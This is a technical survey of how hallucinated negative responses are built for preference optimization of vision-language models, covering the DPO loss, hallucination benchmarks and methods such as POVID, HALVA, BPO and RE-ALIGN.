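# Constructing hallucinated negative responses for multimodal preference optimization

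## Rejected responses in preference training against hallucination

A vision-language model (also abbreviated LVLM, VLLM or MLLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. When these models describe a photograph or answer questions about it, their answers often contain hallucinations, which are details the photograph does not support, such as an absent object, a wrong colour or an extra person.

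One common remedy for hallucination is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for training language models. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected response, or negative. To reduce hallucination, researchers use a faithful answer as the chosen response and a hallucinated one as the negative. Existing image datasets supply plenty of faithful answers, but most hallucinated answers must come from elsewhere, and methods differ in where they get them.

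### How a model writes an answer and where it goes wrong

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, describe. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting module maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. A sampling rule picks one token, the token joins the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to prompt $x$ about image $m$ is then a product over its tokens:

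$$\pi(y \mid x, m) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t})$$

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for generative models in general. When a model predicts each word from both the image and the earlier words, a strong association between words can outweigh what is in the picture.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, illustrate this with an image of a table setting that shows a plate, where the text so far is "there are a knife and". When they add a moderate amount of noise to the image, the model's most likely next word changes from "plate" to "fork". They suggest this happens because plates and forks often appear together in the training data. With much more noise, the most likely word becomes "pixel", presumably because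 the noise is by then the most noticeable thing in the image.

Captioning systems made the same mistake years earlier. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. A model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first for the last position, while a model given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in four vision-language models. Roughly half of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in COCO, a large set of annotated photographs that supplied much of the training data. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear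 with one. These are correlations, but they fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation.

Besides mentioning absent objects, an answer can give a real object the wrong attribute (a red knife where the knife is silver), the wrong count (two knives where there is one), or the wrong relation to another object (a knife lying on the plate when it lies beside it). Benchmarks classify these errors differently. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats number as an attribute, together with state and action, and the only relation it tests is whether two objects touch. Of the nine models tested, GPT-4V answered 84% of the relation questions correctly, and the other eight answered between 59% and 74%. Those are 2023 models, but the result is a reason to consider errors in attributes, counts and relations too, since most of the popular measures cover only objects.

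### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO measures every change against a reference model, which is the model as it stood before DPO. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. For any answer, define

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)}$$

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the model near its starting point. The difference $\Delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ is the margin of the pair, and the loss for one pair is

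$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training averages this over all pairs. The gradient, which determines each update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the term with $y_w$ raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and the term with $y_l$ lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ weights the whole update. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every margin $\Delta$ is zero and every pair has weight 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, and at a margin of 3 it is about 0.05, so the pair contributes very little.

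Suppose the chosen answer begins "There are a knife and a plate" and the rejected one begins "There are a knife and a fork". The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The tokens before "plate" and "fork" have the same probabilities in both answers, so their terms cancel in the margin and in the gradient. The update comes entirely from "plate", "fork" and whatever follows them. If the rejected answer also differs in tone, length or opening words, those differences enter the gradient too, and the loss does not distinguish them from the error about the fork.

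The DPO loss falls when the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers widens, even if both answers become less likely. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) work through a case where the reference model gives the chosen answer probability 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that training cuts these to 0.2 and 0.01. The margin is then $\beta(\log 0.5 - \log 0.1)$, or about $1.6\beta$, so the loss has improved although the faithful answer is half as likely as before. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be no more faithful. Cho and colleagues observed this kind of shift when they trained a language model on text.

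They attribute it to the rejected half of the loss. Although the gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are equal in size, the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)$, which grows without limit as that answer becomes rare. *InfoPO* (2025) makes the same analysis and adds that the chosen answer can lose likelihood because the two answers share tokens. The shared prefix cannot be the cause, since its terms cancel exactly. The drop would have to come from later words that occur in both answers after different beginnings, where lowering a word's probability in one context can also lower it in the other.

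Cho and colleagues replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture that includes the reference model, which keeps that term from growing without bound. Most work on hallucination leaves the loss largely as it is and modifies the data instead, where the rejected answer is the obvious place to start.

### Injected, provoked and mined negatives

A hallucinated answer can arise in three ways. Suppose the correct answer is "There are a knife and a plate on the table."

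An *injected negative* is a correct answer into which a rule or a language model has written errors. A language model told to add one plausible mistake might return "There are a knife and a fork on the table" (an invented example). The model being trained does not write any part of this response.

A *provoked negative* is an answer that the model itself gives to a degraded or altered input. In Zhou and colleagues' figure, for example, the noisy picture makes "fork" the most likely next word. The strength of the noise matters, because too much can make the model describe pixels instead of a plausible wrong object such as a fork, and training against that answer would teach it little.

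A *mined negative* is an answer that the model gives to the normal input and in which a detector or judge has found an error. For example, the model might describe the clear picture as "The table holds a knife and a fork, ready for a meal" (also an invented example), and a checker with access to the image would flag the fork. If the model describes the picture correctly, the picture yields no mined negative.

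All three routes can produce the same rejected sentence. An injected "fork" and a mined "fork" in otherwise identical pairs produce identical updates, as long as the loss scores both the preferred and rejected answers against the original picture. The routes differ in which errors they tend to yield and in how closely the surrounding text resembles the model's own writing. Yang and colleagues argue that this resemblance matters a great deal, because DPO learns poorly from answers that the reference model would almost never produce.

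Their own classification divides the methods differently. *Hallucination injection* corresponds to injected negatives. *Hallucination recognition* and *self evolution* both take the rejected answer from the model's normal output, so both yield mined negatives. The two categories differ in the chosen answer, which is an expert's correction in hallucination recognition and a better answer from the same model in self evolution. They place Zhou and colleagues' POVID under injection, although POVID also uses provoked negatives.

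### Rejected images

Some methods spoil the image and leave the text alone. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, take one correct answer $y_w$ and pair it with two pictures: the original $m_w$ and a worse version $m_l$, which they make by rotating, cropping or adding noise. The loss has the familiar shape, but the image varies and the answer stays fixed:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m_l)}\right)$$

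In the table example, training would raise the probability of "a knife and a plate" given the clear picture, relative to its probability given the noisy one. The aim is to make the answer depend on the visual evidence rather than on learned word patterns alone.

Rejected images and provoked negatives are easy to confuse because both can start from a noisy photograph. To provoke a negative, one feeds the noisy photograph to the model and keeps the false text it generates. A rejected image involves no false text, so using one does not show how to make a hallucinated answer. Fu and colleagues use rejected images alongside ordinary rejected responses, and Yang and colleagues likewise add distorted images to a loss that already contains text pairs.

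### How researchers measure hallucination

Most papers report some of the following measures.

| Measure | What it reports | Better |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, object level | Share of mentioned objects that are not in the image | Lower |
| CHAIR, sentence level | Share of captions with at least one such object | Lower |
| AMBER hallucination rate (Hal) | Share of descriptions with at least one unsupported object | Lower |
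| AMBER coverage (Cover) | Share of the annotated objects that the description mentions | Higher |
| Object HalBench | The two CHAIR rates, by response and by mention, on detailed descriptions | Lower |
| MMHal-Bench score | Average rating from a GPT-4 judge | Higher |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Share of answers with a rating below 3 | Lower |
| POPE | Accuracy or F1 on yes/no questions about objects | Higher |

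CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks captions against COCO's 80 object categories, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if either the labelled outlines or the human-written captions include it, because using only one source gave hallucination rates that were too high. For a picture with a knife but no fork, the caption "There are a knife and a fork" scores 1/2 at object level and 1 at sentence level.

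The name "sentence-level" is out of date. Rohrbach and colleagues scored short captions, whereas *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows the current standard protocol, which asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and counts the whole description as one unit. Longer answers have more room for error, which raises the rate. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the sentence-level rate of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. At object level, the ranking of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT, reversed. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates under both prompts and wrote the shortest captions, averaging about eight words. CHAIR does not detect a wrong colour, count or relation, or an invented object outside the 80 categories.

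**Object HalBench** inherits those limits. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) still restricts it to the same 80 categories. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses 300 COCO validation images and eight prompts, and has ChatGPT pick out the objects in each answer because exact word matching missed some and misread others. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports results under the same name but uses 500 images, one prompt and exact matching. Object HalBench figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same protocol. A model can also get a better rate by saying less, so *SARGO* (2026), which tests the newer Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 models, reports how many of the annotated objects each model mentions.

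AMBER measures both hallucination rate and coverage. Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images from test sets and copyright-free sources, to avoid pictures the models had trained on, and had annotators list every visible object, including the carpet and the floor. The two measures should be read together. Qwen-VL had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4V (23.6% against 30.7%), but it also had much lower coverage (49.4% against 67.1%), and a larger share of the objects it mentioned were wrong (5.5% against 4.6%).

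AMBER's main gap is its limited vocabulary. Its scoring excludes every noun missing from the benchmark's object list, which removes harmless words like "picture" and "side" but also any hallucinated object that annotators didn't list. The description task covers only objects, and separate yes/no questions cover attributes and relations.

**MMHal-Bench**, from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), is broader, with 96 open-ended questions in eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that are not there. A text-only GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer. Its verdicts on whether an answer hallucinated agreed with human judges in 94% of the cases checked. With so few questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage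 point, and each question type has only 12 questions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* acknowledges that short or evasive answers can also score well.

POPE, by Li and colleagues, tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", with equal numbers of present and absent objects. The absent objects are chosen at random, from those frequent in the dataset, or, in the adversarial setting, from those that usually appear with objects in the picture, such as a fork when there is a knife. POPE doesn't cover counts, attributes or positions. It tests recognition rather than writing, and a model that correctly says there is no fork may still mention one when describing the image. F1 scores also need careful reading, since MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to nearly every question in the random setting and scored 66.7% on F1 with only 50% accuracy.

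POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images and found that the ranking of models changed noticeably. Label errors may now account for much of the remaining error on POPE. *SpecLook* (2026), a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture, gave 234 such answers that POPE marks wrong. Of these, 137 were right under the corrected labels, 41 were on questions that RePOPE had discarded as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors. A gain of a point or so on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence that one kind of negative works better than another.

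## Writing errors into a correct answer

To make an injected negative, a researcher takes an answer good enough to serve as the chosen response, rewrites it with selected details falsified, and pairs the two versions under the same image and prompt. The original answers usually come from datasets that developers use to train vision-language models. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* that this saves labelling preferences by hand. However, another model often wrote these answers. One of the paper's sources, ShareGPT-V, consists of captions by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, so any mistake GPT-4V made goes into training as preferred text.

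### Swapping by rule

Writing the error with a fixed rule takes the least compute. Given "There are a knife and a plate on the table", a program can replace "plate" with an object from a list, or add an object to the sentence. It can also change the knife's color from silver to red, or the number of knives from one to two.

The replacement has to be plausible. A model could reject "There are a knife and a giraffe on the table" without seeing the picture, so it would learn little about vision from the pair. "Fork" is a better choice because, as Li and colleagues found, models often invent objects that usually appear alongside the ones in a picture.

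In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) build a lookup table of the concepts that often occur alongside each object in a large annotated dataset. They replace an object with one of these concepts only if the concept does not appear in the image.

An inserted error must be false of the image, which is hard to guarantee because a program can consult only the annotations, and annotations miss things, as Rohrbach and colleagues found with COCO's. A rule that relies on an incomplete list can add a fork to the description of an image that already contains one, and training then penalises a true statement.

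Co-occurrence lists also don't depend on the sentence in which a word appears. For "pear" in a description of a farmers' market, Sarkar and colleagues' list contains tomato, gummed label, container, writing and hair. A random pick would often produce nonsense, so they give the list to Google's Gemini model and ask it to choose the term that sounds most appropriate.

Yes/no questions need no such help, because the negative is the opposite answer. If the correct reply to "Is the cup located on the left side of the table?" is yes, the rejected reply is no.

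### Rewriting with a language model

Zhou and colleagues left the choice of error to GPT-4V. For POVID, they drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset used to train LLaVA, and kept the original answers as chosen responses. The sample includes captions, simple questions and questions that need reasoning. They gave GPT-4V the image, the question and the original answer.

For captions, they asked for a "highly confusing" version that keeps the main meaning of the original but is incorrect for the image. They suggested several kinds of error:

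- an object that tends to appear in such scenes but is absent from this one
- a wrong number of things, or a wrong relation between them
- a changed attribute, such as colour or appearance

GPT-4V gets separate instructions for questions. If the answer is short, it inserts a wrong quantity, object or property. If the question needs reasoning, it first rewrites the original answer as a reason followed by a result, then writes a second version with errors in the reason. It changes the result only if the faulty reason leads to a different one.

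Some pairs therefore share a correct conclusion and differ only in the reasoning that leads to it. Training on these pairs makes sense because a model can reach the right answer after misreading the image. But the conclusion comes after the two responses diverge, so its terms do not cancel in the DPO loss, and training also lowers the likelihood of the correct conclusion when it follows the flawed reasoning.

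Used alone, the GPT-4V negatives cut LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR rate from 66.8% to 39.6%, before Zhou and colleagues added any provoked ones.

In Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO), Pi and colleagues deliberately use a weaker model, Vicuna, to rewrite the correct answers. Vicuna is the open language model inside LLaVA and takes no images on its own, so the prompt includes the instruction "Pretend that you can see the image." The prompt then gives instructions to change details, for instance by adding objects or altering attributes, and to keep the result "common in reality". It ends with several worked examples, followed by the new question and answer.

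The examples vary in quality. In a good one, a watch with a circular face, a black strap and no visible hands becomes a watch with a rectangular face, a brown strap and hands pointing towards three o'clock. The bezel, dial and numerals change too, but the description keeps its structure and both versions are plausible, so a model needs the picture to tell which is right. In another example, an old man crosses a street with people on the pavements and cars going by. The rewritten version says, in one sentence, that a woman is running towards a car and that there are no cars on the street. A model could reject this version without the picture because it contradicts itself, and it is also much shorter than the original. One example, about the price of a knife, has no rewritten answer at all.

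The BPO dataset contains 167,710 samples, about ten times as many as POVID's. It draws in roughly equal parts on ShareGPT-V captions, questions about text-heavy images, and LLaVA-Instruct conversations. It also includes negatives that LLaVA wrote from noisy image features. Pi and colleagues do not test the injected negatives without the noisy ones, so one cannot tell from BPO's results how much injection contributed.

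### Penalising only the altered phrases

POVID and BPO both train with losses that score whole answers. Sarkar and colleagues argue that such losses are poorly suited to hallucination, because the error is usually in a particular word or phrase. Their method, HALVA, makes edits that a program can locate exactly and penalises only those edits.

The method starts from Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images in which people have described many separate regions. Gemini receives an image with its region descriptions and is told to write a correct description without adding anything new. For one photograph, it describes a young man in a white shirt and blue jeans skateboarding in a skate park. The list of objects to falsify also comes from the annotations.

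Gemini then rewrites the text without the image. In the closed-set version it picks replacements from the co-occurrence lists. In the open-set version it chooses its own, but is told to replace each object with something of a similar type, such as one animal with another. The skateboarder becomes a young woman in a black dress and red sneakers, rollerblading in a roller rink. The full dataset has about 21,500 pairs, of which roughly 9,000 are closed-set, 11,000 open-set and 1,500 inverted yes/no answers.

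Because the rewriting keeps the structure of the sentence, each false phrase has a true counterpart. Take "A young man in a white shirt" and "A young woman in a black dress". The phrase pairs are "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress". Write $P(c_i)$ for the probability the model gives to the $i$-th correct phrase, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities given the image, the prompt and the preceding text. Write $P(h_i)$ for the same quantity for the hallucinated phrase. With $N$ altered phrases, the loss is

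$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

Each term equals $-\log\sigma(\log P(c_i) - \log P(h_i))$, which has the same form as the DPO loss but compares phrases instead of whole answers and uses no reference model. This loss omits the words "in a", whereas DPO would include them because they follow "man" in one answer and "woman" in the other, so their terms do not cancel. DPO training would then lower the probability of "in a" after the wrong word, even though the phrase itself is correct.

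Dropping the reference model also means that an injected phrase the model would almost never write has almost no influence on training. Before training, DPO gives every pair the weight 1/2, however unlikely the rejected answer is. In HALVA's loss, the weight on a phrase pair is $P(h_i)/(P(c_i)+P(h_i))$. If the model gives the correct phrase probability 0.3 and the false one 0.1, the weight is 0.25. If the false phrase instead has probability 0.001, the weight is about 0.003.

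This loss does nothing to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, so Sarkar and colleagues add a second term that measures how far the model's token predictions have moved from the reference model's on a set of correct answers. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the term's strength. They use $\alpha = 0.4$ for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the model's caption for a painting repeated "white houses" and "pink houses" endlessly.

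With both terms, HALVA lowered the sentence-level CHAIR rate of that model from 50.0% to 41.4%. Its AMBER hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 32.2%, while coverage rose from 51% to 53%, so the model did not improve by saying less. Its score on TextVQA, a general test of reading text in images, barely changed. The larger 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved much less on descriptions, with its AMBER hallucination rate falling only from 30.5% to 30.4%.

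Sarkar and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the data or the loss. They used their injected pairs with HA-DPO, an earlier DPO method that builds its own pairs from the model's descriptions. With the injected pairs, HA-DPO had an object-level CHAIR rate of 14.6%, close to the untrained model's 15.4%. With its original pairs the rate was 11.0%, and HALVA's data and loss together gave 11.7%.

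On MME-Hall, a set of yes/no questions about existence, count, position and colour with a maximum score of 800, training on the injected pairs gave a higher score (631.7) than training on HA-DPO's own pairs (618.3). Both scores were below the untrained model's 648.3, while HALVA scored 665.0. So HALVA's result depends heavily on its loss, and under DPO the injected pairs did little to improve image descriptions.

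### Labels, error types and detectors

Injection is appealing because the researcher knows which answer is wrong without checking. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of sampling two answers and asking a judge to rank them. Both may be false, in which case the model learns a hallucination from the preferred one. Pi and colleagues add that when two answers are of similar quality, even human preferences between them are noisy. Injection avoids both problems and needs no object detector or judge, which would introduce its own mistakes.

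Injection also lets the researcher decide what kind of error to train on. The HALVA experiments show how much this can matter. Sarkar and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on different parts of their data, always with the phrase-level loss:

| Training pairs | CHAIR, sentence level (lower is better) | AMBER Hal (lower is better) | AMBER yes/no F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 |
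| Closed-set | 45.0 | 34.7 | 73.9 |
| Open-set | 39.6 | 33.3 | 73.1 |
| Closed-set and open-set | 43.6 | 34.0 | 74.1 |
| Closed-set, open-set and yes/no | 41.4 | 32.2 | 83.4 |

Pairs of descriptions reduced hallucination in descriptions but did not improve answers to yes/no questions. Adding the 1,500 inverted answers, about 7% of the data, raised the yes/no score by more than nine points. LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" to most questions, and these pairs correct that bias.

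The hallucinated label is wrong, though, if the edit doesn't introduce an error. One of HALVA's published pairs has the correct caption "A man is snowboarding down a snowy slope at night." The version labeled as hallucinated describes a person snowboarding down a snowy hill, which is just as true. In the farmers' market example, Gemini changed "boxes and crates" to "containers and signs", so one replacement is still accurate and the other makes no sense.

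Gemini did not have the image, so it could not check its replacements against it. Zhou and colleagues give GPT-4V the image and require the new caption to be incorrect for it, which should catch some replacements that happen to be true. This requires paying for a stronger model that can process images, and that model may also misread the image.

### Errors the model would not make

The main objection to injecting errors is that they don't come from the model being trained. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* groups injection with other methods that edit responses from outside the model, and argues that such edits move the training data away from what the model would write.

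HALVA's data illustrate the gap between constructed and real errors. Its detailed descriptions average 71 words and contain about 11 altered phrases, or one for every six words. Sarkar and colleagues also show a real error from LLaVA-1.5, which listed a fork, a knife, a spoon and a toothpick for a picture of utensils made of Lego. Three of the four objects were right, and the fourth often appears with them. A model that makes this kind of mistake is unlikely to need training to avoid calling a skate park a roller rink.

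One way researchers have tried to answer this objection is to inject errors that resemble the model's own. POVID's instructions specify co-occurring objects for this reason, as do HALVA's closed-set lists. The evidence for this approach is weak. In the HALVA comparison, replacements from co-occurrence lists reduced hallucination less than replacements Gemini generated without a list, on both CHAIR and AMBER.

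That may be because the lists contain many odd options, like hair for pears, or because the open-set sample was slightly larger. The test also replaced most of the objects in each description, whereas a model typically adds one or two wrong objects to a mostly correct description. A co-occurring object might work better as a single addition, but this experiment did not test that.

BPO has Vicuna, LLaVA's own language component, write the errors. Pi and colleagues argue that a vision-language model hallucinates largely because it falls back on patterns from its text training, which involved far more data than its training on images. If so, the details Vicuna adds as typical of a scene should be close to those LLaVA produces when it makes too little use of the image. The argument is reasonable, but Vicuna is given the correct answer and told to change it, which is a different task from describing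 an image, so its errors may not be the ones LLaVA would make.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, go further and have the vision-language model itself supply the false details. They consider direct corruption of correct answers a brute-force approach that fails to produce natural hallucinations, and they use image retrieval instead. They sampled 11,000 images from LLaVA-Instruct-150K and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate questions and answers about them. Their procedure for making the negative has four steps:

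1. GPT-4o mini blanks out the words for objects, attributes and relations in the chosen answer.
2. An image encoder turns every training image into a vector, and a search finds the images whose vectors are closest to the original's.
3. The vision-language model fills in the blanks with the closest of these images as its input, in place of the original.
4. A text encoder compares the completed answer with the chosen one. If their similarity is below 0.95, the completed answer becomes the rejected response. Otherwise the procedure moves on to the next image, and it drops the example if no image gives a different enough answer.

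The method combines injection and provocation. It keeps the sentence structure of the trusted answer and takes the false details from the model's response to an altered input. Because the substitute image resembles the original, the details should fit the scene. To check the resemblance, Xing and colleagues used a model that scores how well text and images match. A caption of the original image scored 0.278 on average with the original, 0.238 with a retrieved image and 0.069 with a random one.

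Because the rejected answer resembles the chosen one, it is less certain to be wrong. In *RE-ALIGN*'s illustration, the chosen answer describes a man and his dog on a beach, "either jogging or walking" where the land meets the water. After the blanks are filled, they are "either walking or standing" where the ocean meets the beach. The only possible error is "standing", since the new description of the shoreline is as good as the old one. The 0.95 threshold measures how much the text has changed, so an answer can pass it and still be correct. *RE-ALIGN* therefore gives up one advantage of injecting errors, which is knowing that the rejected answer is wrong.

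Xing and colleagues also train with the retrieved picture as a rejected image, but they report one run with the ordinary DPO loss, which isolates the effect of the text pairs. In that run, accuracy on the three POPE settings rose by 0.04 to 0.13 points over the untrained LLaVA-1.5. With the rejected images included, the gains were 0.06 to 0.51 points. Differences this small mean little because POPE has known label errors. The paper's hallucination tests, POPE and HallusionBench, consist of questions, so they do not show whether more natural errors help in long descriptions, where they seem most likely to help.

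They also tried lowering the similarity threshold to 0.85, which keeps only negatives that differ more from the chosen answer. POPE accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points in two settings and fell by 0.1 in the adversarial one. TextVQA accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 57.3%.

*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) tests the objection more directly. It presents SANTA, a video captioning method that trains a model against hallucinations the model generates itself. One experiment changed only the source of the errors, replacing those hallucinations with negatives that a text-only GPT-4 model wrote using the same strategy as HALVA's. The self-generated negatives gave better scores for both objects and actions. However, this is a single comparison on one set of video captions, and SANTA's training objective is not DPO.

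## Provoking errors by degrading or altering the input

A model's own errors, like those SANTA uses, are hard to collect when the model describes clear photographs correctly. Degrading the photographs makes errors more frequent, and the model still writes the responses itself.

### Why a weak image brings out word statistics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, use Bayes' rule to split the odds that a model claims an object is present into two parts. Write $z=1$ if the model claims the object is there and $z=0$ if it does not, with $x$ for the text and $m$ for the image:

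$$\log\frac{p(z{=}1\mid x,m)}{p(z{=}0\mid x,m)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(m\mid z{=}1,x)}{p(m\mid z{=}0,x)}}_{\text{evidence in the image}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(z{=}1\mid x)}{p(z{=}0\mid x)}}_{\text{expectation from the text}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far is "There are a knife and a", and that the text alone makes a fork three times as likely as no fork. A clear photograph of a table without a fork might divide those odds by 20, which makes them 3 to 20, and the model leaves the fork out. If noise hides most of the table, the photograph might only halve the original odds, which makes them 3 to 2, and the model mentions a fork, although the expectation from the text has not changed. Real models do not compute the two terms separately, so the formula describes only their behaviour.

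Pi and colleagues show a similar shift with a photograph of a bear. As they add noise, the model's score for "bear" falls and the scores for "person", "man", "people" and "woman" rise until they overtake it. Unlike "fork" after "knife", "person" has no particular link to a bear. It is a common word, so noise can bring out a model's bias toward common words as well as its associations between particular objects.

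### How much noise to add

POVID adds noise to the image itself. Zhou and colleagues define the image after $k$ noising steps as

$$m(k) = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; m + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\xi_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k}\xi_i$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and each $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The product $\bar\xi_k$ shrinks with every step, so the original image counts for less and the noise for more. At $\bar\xi_k = 0.75$ the image has weight 0.87 and the noise 0.5. At $\bar\xi_k = 0.1$ the weights are 0.32 and 0.95. The paper's appendix gives a formula for $\xi$ with values between 0.00001 and 0.005. These values make sense only as $1-\xi$, the amount of noise each step adds, because a product of such small numbers would erase the image at the first step.

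In the table example, only moderate noise, which changes the model's answer from "plate" to "fork", gives a useful negative. Under light noise the model still answers correctly, and under heavy noise it answers "pixel", which is arguably accurate for the picture it received. Zhou and colleagues advise that a person should still be able to recognise the image easily.

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that training on negatives generated with heavy noise can increase hallucination. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B write negatives for 6,000 images at noise step 800, then trained the same model on them with DPO. Its sentence-level CHAIR rate rose from 51.2% to 62.8%, and its AMBER hallucination rate rose from 35.1% to 47.5%. Coverage also rose, from 51.8% to 58.7%, so the model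 mentioned more real objects as well as more invented ones. They tested only one noise level, so their results don't show at what level noise starts to do harm.

### POVID: noise during training

POVID first trains for three passes over the injected pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. A fourth pass adds provoked negatives, which the training program builds as it goes. For each position $i$ in the correct answer $y_w$, the negative receives the token that the current model ranks highest, given the noisy image $m^n$ and the *correct* answer's preceding words:

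$$y^n_{l,i} = \arg\max_{v}\; \pi_\theta(v \mid x, m^n, y_{w,<i})$$

Suppose the correct answer is "There are a knife and a plate on the table". At the position of "plate", the model receives the noisy image and "There are a knife and a", and it picks "fork". At the next position it receives "There are a knife and a plate", because the rule always supplies the correct preceding words, and it probably picks "on". The result is "There are a knife and a fork on the table".

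One mistake therefore cannot lead to further ones, and most of the negative matches the correct answer. The model can also produce all the tokens in a single pass, since every preceding word is known in advance. This takes little compute, so new negatives can be built throughout training to reflect the model's current errors. For example, once "fork" is no longer the model's top prediction under noise, it stops appearing in the negatives.

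The rule can also produce broken sentences, because no word depends on the negative's own earlier words. Suppose the correct answer contains "a red knife". If the model predicts "knife" after "a" and again after "a red", the negative will contain "a knife knife". Training against such phrases teaches the model little about the image.

The loss combines both kinds of negative, with $y^t_l$ for the injected one and $y^n_l$ for the provoked one:

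$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)} - \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^t_l\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t_l\mid x,m)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^n_l\mid x,m^n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^n_l\mid x,m^n)}\right)$$

The last term uses the noisy image, so the opening words that the two answers share no longer cancel. Training raises the probability of "There are a knife and a" given the clear image and lowers it given the noisy one, which partly has the effect of rejecting the noisy image. If the noise is too weak to change any word, the negative is the same as the correct answer, and training raises that sentence's probability on the clear image while lowering it on a nearly identical one.

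Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each kind of negative alone and with both:

| Negatives | CHAIR, sentence level (lower is better) | CHAIR, object level (lower is better) | POPE (higher is better) | MMHal-Bench score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| Injected only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| Noise only | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 |
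| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

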